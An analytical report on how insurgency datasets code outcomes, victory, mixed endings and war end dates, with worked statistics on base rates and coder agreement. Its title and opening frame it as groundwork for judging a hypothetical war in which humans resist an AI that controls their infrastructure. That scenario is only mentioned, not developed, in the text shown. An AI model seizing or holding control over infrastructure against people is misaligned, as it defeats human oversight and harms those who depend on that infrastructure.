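# How conflict datasets code insurgency outcomes, and how far their findings extend to a conflict between humans and an AI

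## What large conflict datasets record

An insurgency is a protracted violent struggle by a non-state group against the authority that governs a territory. That authority, called the incumbent, may be a national government or an occupying power, and its efforts to defeat or contain the insurgents are called counterinsurgency (COIN). Political scientists and military analysts have compiled hundreds of these wars into tables. Each row is one conflict, and the columns record such things as when the war began and ended, whether a foreign state armed the rebels, and who won. Social scientists call such a table a large-N dataset, where N is the number of cases.

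Commentators often quote results from conflict datasets as plain facts about war, for example that insurgents win about a third of the time, or that insurgents with foreign support win more often. To judge how far such a figure applies, we need to know what was measured and how. This report therefore describes the datasets before asking whether their findings could inform a judgement about a conflict that has never happened, in which humans resist an AI that controls the infrastructure they depend on.

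The base rate of insurgent victory, meaning the share of cases that insurgents won, depends on which cases are counted. *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki 2010), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Marine Corps, sorted 89 insurgencies into 28 government wins, 26 insurgent wins, 19 mixed outcomes and 16 wars still running. Insurgents therefore won 29 percent of all cases, 36 percent of the wars that had ended, and 48 percent of the wars with a clear winner. Other RAND researchers counted government losses in 22 of 30 cases (73 percent) in one study and 31 of 59 (53 percent) in the next. The results vary between studies because each included different wars and classified the endings differently.

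### The main datasets

Most of the specialised tables are based on a few general lists of wars. The Correlates of War project, which American political scientists began in the 1960s, lists wars since 1816 and requires about 1,000 battle deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden requires only 25 battle deaths in a year, so it includes many small conflicts. James Fearon and David Laitin published a list of 127 civil wars in 2003, in a study of why such wars break out. Their rule for including a war has three parts, which Connable and Libicki set out in an appendix. Agents of a state must be fighting an organised non-state group that wants to take over the government, take power in a region or change policy by force. The war must have killed at least 1,000 people, with a yearly average of at least 100. At least 100 of the dead must come from each side, which excludes one-sided massacres.

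RAND's three tables all start from the Fearon and Laitin list. The first has 89 cases and the second has 30. Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill analysed the 30 cases in *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010) and described each one in a companion volume of case studies. *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke, Grill and colleagues, 2013) then extended that set to 71.

Two academic datasets reach much further back. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson collected 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, including only wars in which the rebels fought as guerrillas. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Arreguín-Toft drew mainly on Correlates of War for a set of asymmetric conflicts, meaning wars in which one side was far stronger on paper. The Dupuy Institute, a military-history research group, also has a database. According to its *Insurgencies, Civil Conflicts, And Messy Endings*, the database holds 83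 cases, of which 42 were counterinsurgent successes and 11 were indeterminate.

| Dataset | Period | Cases | What gets in | Outcome categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlates of War | from 1816 | several hundred | wars with about 1,000 battle deaths | winner, or none |
| Uppsala | from 1946 | grows every year | conflicts with 25 battle deaths in a year | victory, agreement, ceasefire, low activity |
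| Fearon and Laitin | 1945–1999 | 127 | civil wars with 1,000 deaths in all, 100 a year, 100 on each side | made to study how wars start |
| Lyall and Wilson | 1800–2005 | 286 | insurgencies fought by guerrilla methods | win, draw, loss |
| Arreguín-Toft | 1800–1998 | 197 | wars with a power ratio of at least 5:1 | strong side won or lost |
| Connable and Libicki | 1934–2006 | 89 | Fearon and Laitin's list, cut and extended | government win, insurgent win, mixed, ongoing |
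| *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* | 1978–2008 | 30 | the 30 most recently begun wars that had ended | COIN win or loss |
| Paul and colleagues | 1944–2010 | 71 (59 in the statistical tests) | insurgencies that had ended | COIN win or loss |
| Dupuy Institute | after 1945 | 83 | insurgencies, interventions, stabilisation operations | success, failure, indeterminate |

Uppsala issues a new version of its data every year, but each RAND table describes conflicts as of a single date. A reader who consults the 89-case table in late 2026 will see them as RAND's analysts did in 2006.

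Datasets in the table can produce the same number while measuring different things. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a reading note on the book that grew out of Arreguín-Toft's article, reproduces his count of victories by half-century. Weak actors won 11.8 percent of 34 wars between 1800 and 1849, and 51.2 percent of 43 wars between 1950 and 1999. Over the full two centuries, they won 57 of 198 wars, or 29 percent (the book's total is one higher than the usual figure for the dataset). Connable and Libicki's insurgents also won 29 percent, but the match is a coincidence. Arreguín-Toft counted any war against a much stronger enemy, including those in which the weak side fielded an ordinary army and lost quickly, while Connable and Libicki counted modern insurgencies and included 16 that nobody had yet won. If anything, Connable and Libicki's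 figure should be compared with Arreguín-Toft's post-1950 figure, which is much higher.

### From a war to a row in a table

Before publishing a finding from conflict data, researchers must decide what counts as a case, when each case ended, who won, how to score the predictors (the variables that might explain the outcome), and which statistical model to fit. Each decision depends on the earlier ones.

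Besides setting a death threshold, coders must decide where one war ends and the next begins. Afghanistan has four rows in Connable and Libicki's table: the war against the Soviet-backed government, the fighting that followed it, the war against the Taliban government and the insurgency against the American-led coalition. Only the last was still going on when RAND collected the data. The other three reappear in the 30-case study, all as losses for the government side. Coding those three as one long civil war would turn three losses into one. RAND also split the Philippines into two rows where Fearon and Laitin had one, and combined Tibet cases that they had listed separately.

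Conflict datasets can disagree even about when a war ended. Communist guerrillas in Malaya took up arms against British rule in 1948, and three of the datasets agree on that date. For the end of the war, Connable and Libicki give 1960, when the government lifted the state of emergency. Arreguín-Toft gives 1957, the year of independence, and Paul and colleagues give 1955. The war's recorded length is therefore twelve, nine or seven years, which matters to anyone studying whether time favours the government. The choice of end date also affects every column that describes conditions at the end of the war.

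The rules for deciding who won differ a good deal between studies, and they leave much to the judgment of the person applying them. At RAND, the analyst assigned to a war judged its outcome.

To score the predictors for its 89 cases, RAND assigned the wars to analysts, most of whom already knew the region, and asked them to fill in two questionnaires during 2006. Some answers became outdated. For example, the analysts rated the Taliban as marginally competent, but Connable and Libicki concede that this was no longer true by the time they published and may have been wrong even in early 2006.

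Paul and colleagues recorded far more detail, with nearly 300 factors for each war, but they too needed cut-offs. One of their measures, "tangible support", covers the insurgents' supply of recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and sanctuary (territory, usually across a border, where they are largely safe from the incumbent). The scorecard credits a government with reducing tangible support only if it achieved at least three of the reductions on a list, so a government that achieved two gets the same score on this measure as one that achieved none.

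Arreguín-Toft's measure of power is easier to inspect because it is pure arithmetic. He multiplies each side's soldiers by its population, halves the stronger side's result because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and divides it by the weaker side's result. If the ratio is at least five, he codes the war as asymmetric. A side with 3.2 times the soldiers and 3.2 times the people meets this threshold, since 3.2 × 3.2 is a little over ten and half of that is a little over five. A side with ten times as many of each has a ratio of 50:1, but both wars are coded as asymmetric.

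Researchers must also decide when during a long war to measure a predictor. Arreguín-Toft's main predictor is strategy. He calls an approach direct if it aims at the enemy's armed forces and indirect if it aims at the enemy's will to fight, as guerrilla warfare does. In 134 wars, each side kept one strategy throughout. In 29, the strategies changed over time, and Arreguín-Toft used the final pairing of the two sides' strategies. In another ten, several pairings ran side by side, and he averaged them. More than a fifth of the scores therefore depend on a rule for reducing several pairings to one score.

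RAND's later studies handle the same problem in a similar way, by dividing each war into two to five phases and using the scorecard from the decisive one. This is reasonable as history but awkward for forecasting, because people in the middle of a war do not know which phase will be decisive.

The studies also differ in how they analyze their cases. Connable and Libicki mostly split the wars by some feature and tally the outcomes in each group, with a regression in an appendix. Arreguín-Toft correlates strategy with outcome, and finds that strong actors won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, while weak actors won 63 percent of those in which the approaches differed. Paul and colleagues list 15 good counterinsurgency practices and 11 bad ones, and score each war by the number of good practices minus the number of bad ones. All 28 government wins among their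 59 cases have a positive score, and all 31 losses have a negative one. Such a clean separation is rare in social science, and it may not hold for wars outside the dataset.

### Odds, coefficients and confidence intervals

Most findings in this field are reported as odds, which are easy to confuse with probabilities. Odds compare wins with losses, while a probability compares wins with all cases, so odds of 2:1 mean a probability of two in three. This confusion also appears in published work. Connable and Libicki report that anocracies, governments that are democratic in name only, beat insurgents at a ratio of 1:7, and give this as "about 15 percent". A ratio of 1:7 is one win in eight cases, or 12.5 percent, whereas one win in seven would be about 14 percent.

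The best-known result in the same study concerns sponsorship, which is the money, arms, training or troops that a foreign state gives to insurgents. Among wars with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won at odds of 2:1, or 67 percent of the time. Those whose sponsor had withdrawn completely won at odds of 1:4, or 20 percent of the time. The odds ratio, which is the first odds divided by the second, is 8 (2 ÷ 0.25); a value of 1 would mean no difference. In terms of probability, insurgents who kept their sponsor were a little over three times as likely to win (67 ÷ 20), not eight times.

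A regression does the same job with several predictors at once. For an outcome with two values, such as won or lost, researchers usually fit a logistic regression:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the insurgents win, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of their odds. Each *x* is a predictor, and its coefficient *b* is the amount by which the log odds change when that predictor goes up by one. A positive coefficient therefore means the insurgents' odds improve as the predictor rises, and a negative one means they worsen. If *x*₁ is 1 when the sponsor stayed and 0 when it left, and the other predictors are dropped, then *a* is ln(0.25), or −1.39, and *b*₁ is ln(8), or 2.08. When the other predictors are put back, *b*₁ compares wars that are alike on everything else in the equation. It does not adjust for factors the researchers left out,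 and Connable and Libicki warn that their findings are correlations and not necessarily causes.

With few cases, chance alone could produce a large odds ratio, and a confidence interval measures that uncertainty. A 95 percent interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95 percent of the time if the data could be drawn again many times. Its width depends on the number of wars in each group. Suppose, with counts invented to match RAND's two ratios, that sponsored insurgents won 20 wars and lost 10, and that abandoned ones won 2 and lost 8. The log odds ratio is 2.08, and its standard error is the square root of 1/20 + 1/10 + 1/2 + 1/8, which is 0.88. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side and converting back from logarithms gives an interval for the odds ratio of 1.4 to 45. In this example sponsorship is associated with victory, but the interval is so wide that the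 difference could be modest or enormous.

That calculation assumes every entry in the table is correct. If one analyst changed one verdict, so that the abandoned insurgents had 3 wins and 7 losses, the odds ratio would drop from 8 to 4.7. The interval would then run from 0.99 to 22, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

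## How an ending is coded as victory, defeat or draw

Outcome coding is the rule that assigns a war's ending to a category. It is simple for an insurgency like Cuba's, which ended with the rebels in the capital and the president in exile. It is harder for the many insurgencies that both sides survive. In El Salvador, after more than a decade of war, the government stayed in office while the guerrillas gave up their weapons and became a legal political party. Researchers at RAND have coded that ending in two different ways.

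### The competing rules

Lyall and Wilson judge the political result from the incumbent's side. The incumbent wins if it ends the insurgency without making political concessions. It loses if it grants all or nearly all of the insurgents' demands, or if they capture the state. The war is a draw if the incumbent grants some demands and refuses others.

In their RAND study of 89 insurgencies, Connable and Libicki sort outcomes into four types. Insurgents win by overthrowing the government, breaking away with territory, or achieving some other dramatic political success. Governments win by destroying the insurgents' fighting force, their political organisation or both. If the government survived but conceded something, the outcome is mixed. The fourth type covers wars that were still running or had no identifiable ending.

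The line between a mixed ending and a government win is less clear than this suggests. Connable and Libicki also allow governments to win through ordinary politics, which they admit usually takes some concessions. They describe a mixed ending in one place as one where neither side got all it wanted, and in a footnote as one where both sides benefited. The same ending can be coded differently under these two descriptions. Suppose a government crushes a separatist revolt, jails its leaders, and then makes the region's language official. The government has conceded something and the rebels did not get what they wanted, but it would be odd to say that the jailed rebels benefited.

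*Victory Has a Thousand Fathers*, the 30-case study, codes no ending as a draw. Christopher Paul explains the rule in a footnote to *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (2011), a short follow-up for RAND. The researchers counted a mixed ending as a win if it favoured the government and as a loss if it favoured the insurgents. This makes analysis easier, because splitting only 30 cases three ways would leave few in each group. But the negotiated peace in Tajikistan and the total collapse of Mobutu's government in Zaire both appear in the results as "Loss".

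The Uppsala Conflict Data Program instead records the form of the ending. Its categories include peace agreements, ceasefires, government victories and rebel victories. Another category, low activity, covers conflicts in which fighting drops below 25 deaths a year without a settlement or a victory. A further category covers conflicts in which a warring party ceases to exist, for instance because it merges into another group. Coding these categories takes less judgment than deciding who won, because signed agreements are on public record.

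An agreement is weak evidence of who came out ahead, though. Negotiations settled 39 of the 73 concluded wars in Connable and Libicki's table. Governments won 11 of those, insurgents won 11, and 17 had mixed endings. South Africa's transition from white minority rule is among the insurgent wins. Coding every negotiated ending as a draw would therefore remove 22 wars from the wins and losses.

### What the mixed endings do to the base rate

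The base rates of 29, 36 and 48 percent for insurgent victory in Connable and Libicki's table differ only in how the 19 mixed endings and the 16 unfinished wars are counted. Counting mixed endings as partial successes gives a fourth rate, and counting them as full successes gives a fifth.

| Treatment of mixed and ongoing wars | Insurgent success | Government success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count all 89 wars, and only outright wins as success | 26/89 = 29% | 28/89 = 31% |
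| Drop ongoing wars | 26/73 = 36% | 28/73 = 38% |
| Drop ongoing and mixed wars | 26/54 = 48% | 28/54 = 52% |
| Drop ongoing wars, count a mixed ending as half a success | 35.5/73 = 49% | 37.5/73 = 51% |
| Drop ongoing wars, count a mixed ending as a success | 45/73 = 62% | 47/73 = 64% |

Insurgent success thus ranges from 29 to 62 percent, even though every conflict keeps the same verdict. In the last row, the two sides' figures add up to more than 100 percent because each mixed ending counts as a success for both. A writer could therefore correctly cite the table to report that insurgents succeed 62 percent of the time or that governments succeed 64 percent of the time.

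The 36 percent figure is the one to use for how often rebels win outright, while something closer to 62 percent is better for how often they get at least part of what they fought for. The 48 percent figure gives the insurgents' chances only in wars that produce a clear winner. It is less useful for forecasting because nobody knows at the start of a war whether it will produce one.

How a dataset codes mixed endings can also reverse a finding about what helps a government. Connable and Libicki compare wars in which foreign forces fought directly for the government with wars in which the government had no significant outside help. With direct help, governments won 4 wars, lost 5 and had 8 mixed endings. Without outside help, they won 22, lost 17 and had 9 mixed endings. Direct help is therefore associated with a lower government success rate if mixed endings count as defeats (24% against 46%),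 but a slightly higher one if they count as victories (71% against 65%).

| Treatment of mixed endings | Government success with direct foreign help | Government success without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 4/17 = 24% | 22/48 = 46% |
| Leave out | 4/9 = 44% | 22/39 = 56% |
| Count as success | 12/17 = 71% | 31/48 = 65% |

Foreign troops are associated with failure if only outright victory counts as success, but with success if avoiding defeat is enough. The six-point difference in the second case amounts to a single war among the 17. The clearest pattern in these figures is that foreign intervention is associated with mixed endings, which any rule with only two outcomes hides.

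Some researchers keep the middle category and give it a number. In their regression, Connable and Libicki score a government victory as 3, a mixed ending as 2 and an insurgent victory as 0. This scale treats the change from an insurgent victory to a mixed ending as twice as large as the change from a mixed ending to a government victory. That ratio is not based on anything about the wars, and Connable and Libicki acknowledge that treating ranked outcomes as quantities is nonstandard. An ordered logistic regression would avoid the problem because it uses only the ranking of the three outcomes and estimates the spacing from the data.

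### The same wars in two RAND tables

The 30-case study took its wars from the same list as the 89-case table, so individual conflicts can be compared across the two. At least seven conflicts that Connable and Libicki describe as mixed appear as wins or losses in the list Paul published in 2011.

| Conflict | How it ended | 89-case table | 30-case study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| El Salvador, 1979–1992 | peace agreement; the rebels became a legal party | mixed | government win |
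| Tajikistan, 1992–1997 | peace agreement; the opposition received government posts | mixed | government loss |
| Bosnia, 1992–1995 | peace agreement; Bosnian Serbs kept a self-governing territory within the state | mixed | government loss |
| Cambodia, 1978–1992 | peace agreement and a UN-run election | mixed | government loss |
| Congo, 1998–2003 | peace agreement; rebel leaders joined a transitional government | mixed | government loss |
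| Georgia (Abkhazia), 1992–1994 | ceasefire; Abkhazia stayed outside government control | mixed | government loss |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 1992–1994 | ceasefire; Armenian forces held the territory | mixed | government loss |

The war between Nicaragua's Sandinista government and the Contra rebels probably belongs with them. Paul lists it as a government loss. The 89-case table has only two insurgent wins in the Americas, Castro's victory in Cuba and the overthrow of Somoza in Nicaragua, so Connable and Libicki must have scored the Contra war as a mixed ending or a government win.

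The 30-case study codes 73 percent of its wars as government losses, but applying the 89-case table's verdicts to the same wars would lower that share to at most 50 percent, or 15 wars.

RAND codes El Salvador as a government win and Tajikistan as a loss, a distinction that depends on a judgment about whom each ending favoured. Both wars ended in a peace agreement under which the government survived and its armed opponents entered politics. The distinction is reasonable, since the Tajik opposition received a guaranteed share of government posts while the Salvadoran rebels mainly won the right to compete for votes. But a coder who thinks the Salvadoran army ran the better campaign may also be readier to see the peace as favouring the government. If that happened, the finding that good campaigns produce wins would be partly circular. El Salvador also has one of the highest scores on RAND's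 scorecard, so if it had been coded as a loss, the scores would no longer have cleanly separated wins from losses.

Some codings in the 89-case table are also puzzling. Connable and Libicki write that insurgents who achieved de facto autonomy for their region count as winners. The separatists of Transnistria, who broke away from Moldova with Russian support, are accordingly listed as winners. But Abkhazia and Nagorno-Karabakh are coded as mixed, even though they were also outside their governments' control.

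Connable and Libicki also code East Timor as mixed, even though it became independent of Indonesia, because outsiders imposed the result. In their view, calling it an insurgent victory would reveal nothing about how well the insurgents fought. But they count Kosovo and Bangladesh as insurgent wins, though they credit those successes to NATO and India.

Applying either principle consistently would change the base rate. If every breakaway region counts as an insurgent win, Abkhazia, Nagorno-Karabakh and East Timor become wins, and insurgents won 29 of the 73 concluded wars, or 40 percent. If a victory that depended on outside intervention counts as mixed, Kosovo and Bangladesh are no longer wins, and the figure is 33 percent. It would be lower still if other insurgent victories in the table also depended on outside intervention.

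In their discussion of mixed endings, Connable and Libicki describe Northern Ireland as a stalemate that both sides recognised after 25 years. However, their regional totals add up only if it is counted as a government win.

Coders also have to decide which side was the government before they can decide whether it won. Connable and Libicki say this was a judgment call in four wars (Yemen, Bosnia, Sierra Leone and Liberia) and that they mostly went by who held the capital. In North Yemen, republican officers overthrew the royal government in 1962 with Egyptian help. The royalists fled and took up arms, which made them the insurgents. The war ended in a deal that let them share power, so it would be coded much the same whichever side counted as the government. If one side had won outright, that choice would have determined whether the war counted as an insurgent win or a government win.

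### Military success and political success

Most of these rules combine two questions, whether the insurgents could still fight and whether they got what they were fighting for. The answers usually point to the same outcome, but Algeria, Kenya and Vietnam are well-known exceptions.

France had largely beaten the National Liberation Front (FLN) in Algeria by the late 1950s, but Algeria became independent in 1962. Britain had suppressed the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya well before the state of emergency ended, but Kenya became independent in 1963. Both colonial powers won militarily but lost politically. Connable and Libicki count Algeria as an insurgent win and Kenya as a government win, though they admit Kenya is a difficult case.

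One could defend the different verdicts by looking at what became of the organisation that fought. The FLN negotiated Algeria's independence and then governed the country. The Mau Mau fighters were defeated years before Kenya became independent, and most of the politicians who took office had not fought in the forests. The distinction is sensible, but it adds a third question to the other two and works poorly for Vietnam.

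The Vietcong, the insurgents in South Vietnam, suffered enormous losses after their Tet Offensive of 1968. According to Connable and Libicki, the Vietcong had only a supporting role within three years, and the war was almost entirely conventional by 1972. The North Vietnamese army took Saigon with tanks in 1975. The government lost, but it is less clear that an insurgency beat it. Coding South Vietnam as an insurgent win credits the Vietcong with a regular army's victory.

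Whether wars are coded on political or military grounds has a modest effect on the overall base rate. Counting Kenya as an insurgent win on political grounds raises the insurgents' share of the 54 decided wars from 48 to 50 percent. Connable and Libicki list Algeria, Vietnam and South Africa as places where the government contained the insurgents but still lost. Counting all three as government wins on military grounds lowers the insurgents' share from 48 to 43 percent, or 23 wars.

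A single coding decision can matter more in a smaller group. Insurgents won eight of the nine decided wars for independence or majority rule, losing only in Kenya. If Kenya were reclassified, insurgents would have won every decided war in the group.

Another approach compares the result with each side's aims. Patricia Sullivan, a political scientist who studies why powerful states lose limited wars, codes whether the stronger state attained its main political objective. This accounts for wars in which a state won its battles but did not achieve that objective. It also allows for some aims being harder to achieve by force than others. An army can seize territory by itself, but it cannot make a population accept a new government without some cooperation from them.

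The aims are hard to establish. Zhukov (2007), in *Evaluating Success in Counterinsurgency, 1804-2000*, rejects government objectives as a measure of success because they may be vague, unknown, changing, or set too high or too low. He adds that few governments publish their strategic objectives and that autocracies are especially unlikely to. A study comparing democracies with autocracies would therefore have better information about the democracies.

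An insurgency's aims also affect how easily the war can end in a draw. In Connable and Libicki's table, only 4 of the 34 insurgencies that sought independence, majority rule, a Marxist state or an Islamic state had mixed endings. Of the other 55, which mostly sought secession, autonomy or a change of government, 15 did. Compromise is easier over a region's powers than over whether a country should be communist. If two groups end up with autonomy under identical constitutions, the one that demanded independence has half succeeded, while the one that only ever demanded autonomy has won.

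Connable and Libicki consider a rule under which insurgents never lose. They think a lasting government victory requires dealing with the grievances behind the revolt, so one could argue, they write, that the people the insurgents represent win every clearly decided war, even when the insurgents themselves die. The success rate would then be 54 out of 54. They do not use this rule in their counts, but it shows how much the success rate depends on whether "the insurgents" means an armed group or the population it claims to fight for.

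### Lenient and strict definitions of success

Zhukov tested whether the well-known claim that democracies are better than autocracies at winning wars depends on how victory is defined. He collected data on 197 insurgencies from the early nineteenth century onward, had enough information to analyse 191, and coded each from the counterinsurgent's side under two definitions.

Lenient success means the government disrupted the insurgents' ability to keep operating. Zhukov looked at how often they attacked, whether they could find supplies and recruits, and whether they had safe havens. If the same group became active again within two years, he coded the outcome as a failure.

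Strict success requires all of this, and the region must also stay pacified for at least five years, with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths and fewer than 100 civilian deaths each year. The insurgents must also make no credible challenge to the government's authority over the territory for five years.

Three of Zhukov's cases show how the strict and lenient definitions of success differ. In 1911, Ottoman forces failed to suppress a revolt in North Yemen, which effectively broke away, so the case is a failure under both definitions. Around 1920, Britain left the Mahsud tribes in Waziristan unable to sustain their campaign, but sporadic fighting continued and British control did not reach far beyond the garrisons, so the case is a success only under the lenient definition. After the Third Seminole War in Florida, which ended in 1858, most of the remaining Seminole fighters agreed to move west,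 and the United States demobilised its militia and closed or converted its forts. Zhukov codes this as a strict success because the definitions measure control, not justice.

Of the 191 cases, 107 (56 percent) meet the lenient definition and only 32 (17 percent) meet the strict one.

| Group of cases | Lenient success | Strict success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democracies | 78% | 25% |
| Autocracies | 38% | 15% |
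| Regimes in between | 52% | 9% |
| Wars ending before 1914 | 67% | 24% |
| Wars ending 1914–1945 | 59% | 11% |
| Wars ending 1945–1989 | 52% | 14% |
| Wars ending after 1989 | 44% | 20% |

Democracies succeeded about twice as often as autocracies under the lenient definition. Under the strict one, their lead shrank from 40 percentage points to ten. In Zhukov's regressions, which controlled for terrain, historical period, wealth, industrial output and other factors, the odds of lenient success were about four times as high for democracies as for autocracies. For strict success the odds ratio was 0.9, close to no difference, and wealth and industry did more to explain the results. Zhukov concludes that the democratic advantage vanishes under the strict definition.

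That conclusion is a little too strong. The advantage shrinks in the raw percentages and disappears only in the regression. Democracies in Zhukov's data tend to be richer and more industrialised. Adjusting for wealth is correct if wealth makes countries democratic, but if democracy helps to make countries rich, the adjustment removes part of the effect he wants to measure. Zhukov raises this problem but doesn't resolve it.

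The strict regression also includes only 32 successes, which is very few for a model with 22 predictors. The significance statistics that Zhukov prints imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.15 to 5 for the democracy odds ratio, which includes the value of four that he found under the lenient definition. The data are therefore compatible with either no democratic advantage in strict success or a large one.

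Other patterns in his data also depend on the definition of success. The lenient success rate falls steadily from one period to the next, which Zhukov takes as evidence that modern insurgents are harder to beat. The strict rate shows no such decline and was higher after 1989 than during the Cold War, although each period's rate is based on about a dozen successes at most. Under the lenient definition, governments succeeded 82 percent of the time in open country and about 52 percent of the time in cities. Under the strict definition, they did slightly better in cities, at 30 percent compared with 25 percent in open country.

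### Whether a second coder would agree

Researchers usually check judgments like these by having two people code the same cases independently and comparing their answers. Connable and Libicki had a single analyst judge each war, and they report no such check of their outcome codes.

When researchers do run this test, they often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

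κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same totals of wins, losses and draws but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a second coder also counted 28 government wins, 26 insurgent wins and 19 mixed endings among the 73 concluded wars, but agreed with the original coding on only 62 individual wars. The observed agreement is 62/73, or 0.85. The agreement expected by chance is (28/73)² + (26/73)² + (19/73)², or 0.34. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.77, which would satisfy many researchers.

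But kappa does not measure whether the disagreements lean in one direction. In this example they cancel out, and both coders find that insurgents won 36 percent of the wars. If all 11 disagreements were instead wars that the original coder called mixed and the second coder called insurgent wins, kappa would still be 0.77, but the second coder would have 37 insurgent wins, or 51 percent. A study of outcomes should therefore publish the full table comparing the two coders' decisions as well as the kappa.

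The RAND analysts who rated how popular each government was and how competently each side fought already knew how the war had ended. Popularity is hard to measure in a country at war, and an analyst who knows that a government fell may be more inclined to rate it as unpopular. The analysts rated government popularity as low in 23 of the 26 insurgent wins and in only 12 of the 28 government wins. Some of that difference is surely real, but the study provides no way to tell how much comes from hindsight. Having one person code the outcomes and a second rate popularity from documents written during the war would reduce this problem.

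Connable and Libicki acknowledge most of this. They write that a subjective question generally needs a subjective answer, and that analysts can disagree about how to code particular wars. The best defence of their approach is that people who don't use a dataset make the same judgments without stating them. Someone who says that guerrillas usually win has already decided how to count El Salvador and Kenya, perhaps without noticing. The base rate could be recalculated here in several ways only because the RAND studies list their categories, their totals and many of their verdicts.

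This defence works better for some rules than for others. Another researcher could apply and check Zhukov's limit of 1,000 battle deaths a year, at least where records exist. They could not do the same with his test of whether an insurgency can sustain itself, which he says he judged subjectively from the historical literature. The category "Mixed, favoring insurgents" has no published test. Zhukov suggests running each analysis under several definitions, rather than looking for one correct definition, to see which results hold. With a table like Connable and Libicki's, that means moving 19 mixed endings from one column to another and redoing the division.

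## How the date of coding changes the result

Two researchers who share a definition of victory can still code the same war differently if they examine it in different years. RAND's 30-case study codes Turkey's war with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) as ending in a government win in 1999, the year Turkey captured the group's founder, Abdullah Öcalan. But the PKK resumed fighting in 2004, and a researcher who examined the war in 2016, when Turkish troops were fighting the group in south-eastern cities, would have coded it as ongoing. Every outcome in a dataset therefore depends on when the coder thinks the fighting ended and when the researchers stopped collecting data.

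### How long a war must be quiet

A surrender or the capture of a capital gives a war an obvious end date, but many insurgencies fade, so coders need a rule for dating their end. Patricia Sullivan and Johannes Karreth set one out in their *Strategies and Tactics in Armed Conflict (STAC) Dataset Codebook*. If the two sides sign an agreement or one surrenders, the war ends on that date, provided fewer than 25 people die in the following year. If the rebels take over the government, the war ends that day, and any further fighting counts as a new war. In all other cases, the war ends on the last day of the year before deaths drop below 25 a year for at least two years.

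The same threshold also affects which side is coded as the winner. The STAC codebook's category "Government militarily defeated the rebels" includes groups whose violence stays below 25 deaths a year for two years. A group that goes dormant is therefore coded as defeated, even if its leaders are waiting across the border. Another variable records how many months the government stayed in power after the war, up to 60. The codebook's section on outcomes has no equivalent variable for the rebels.

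Under Uppsala's rule, coders end a war sooner but are less ready to name a winner. A single year with fewer than 25 battle deaths ends an "episode" of conflict, and coders judge the outcome only from the last active year and the first inactive one (Kreutz 2021, *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook*). They put wars that fade in the "low activity" category. Kreutz warns that this category can reflect a successful military campaign, a turn to nonviolent methods, an opening for talks, or fighting among the rebels. His example is the Armed Islamic Group (GIA) in Algeria, whose war Uppsala codes as ending in 2003 with low activity. The group carried out occasional attacks for two more years, and its remaining members later joined another group that was still fighting. RAND codes the GIA's war as a government win.

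In the recurrence database that the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2020) describes, a conflict continues as long as any violent event occurs, regardless of the number of deaths. A new episode begins only after at least one calendar year without a violent event.

Suppose an insurgency kills 300 people in its first year and then 40, 15, 60, 20, 10, 5 and 80 in the next seven years, and nobody signs an agreement. Coders applying the three rules to these figures would record different histories.

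| Rule | How the eight years appear in the data |
| --- | --- |
| Uppsala | three episodes (years 1–2, year 4 and year 8); the first two end in low activity |
| Sullivan and Karreth | two wars; the government wins the first in year 4, and the second starts in year 8 |
| PRIO | one war, still running |

Only the second rule produces a government victory, over a group that never stopped killing people.

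The choice of rule also affects how often wars seem to restart. Gates, Nygård and Trappeniers (2016), in *Conflict Recurrence*, counted 159 recurrences among 259 conflicts in Uppsala's data, or 61 percent. Using PRIO's own database, Jarland, Nygård and colleagues (2020), in *How Should We Understand Patterns of Recurring Conflict?*, found that about half of all conflict episodes had recurred, and that conflict had recurred between nearly 35 percent of pairs of opponents. The rate should drop somewhat when a year of light fighting no longer splits a war in two, though the two counts also use different units. The figures in both papers are probably too low as estimates of how many wars will eventually restart, because wars that ended shortly before the data closed had little time to do so.

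### Tables that admit only finished wars

RAND's 30-case study covers insurgencies that began and ended between 1978 and 2008. A war that began in 2000 had to end within eight years to qualify, compared with thirty years for one that began in 1978. In RAND's 89-case table, 52 wars were still running after eight years. No war in the 30-case study began later than 1998.

The missing wars are the long ones. Sri Lanka's war with the Tamil Tigers began in 1983 and ended in 2009, when the army destroyed the group, so this clear government victory came a year too late to be included in the table. Colombia's war with the FARC guerrillas, the communist insurgency in the Philippines and the oldest revolts in Burma are excluded both because they began before 1978 and because they were still going in 2008.

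Leaving out long wars biases the base rate only if they end differently from short ones. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, found that irregular civil wars, the kind fought by guerrillas, last significantly longer than other kinds and tend to end in victory for the incumbent. Rebels do better in conventional wars, where two armies meet in open battle.

The dates in the 30-case study fit this pattern. Governments lost 13 of the 14 wars that lasted five years or less, but only 9 of the 16 longer ones. The median government loss took 5 years, and the median government win took 12.5.

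If Connable and Libicki had kept only the wars in their 89-case table that finished within eight years, they would have had 30 concluded wars instead of 73. Insurgents won 13 of those 30 (43 percent) and governments won 9 (30 percent). Among all 73, insurgents won 36 percent and governments won 38 percent, so the eight-year limit would have made insurgents look like the more frequent winners.

However, I don't think the 30-case study's window explains all of its high loss rate. Many of its short government losses followed the collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, when new states with improvised armies faced separatists, and those wars would have been short whatever the closing date.

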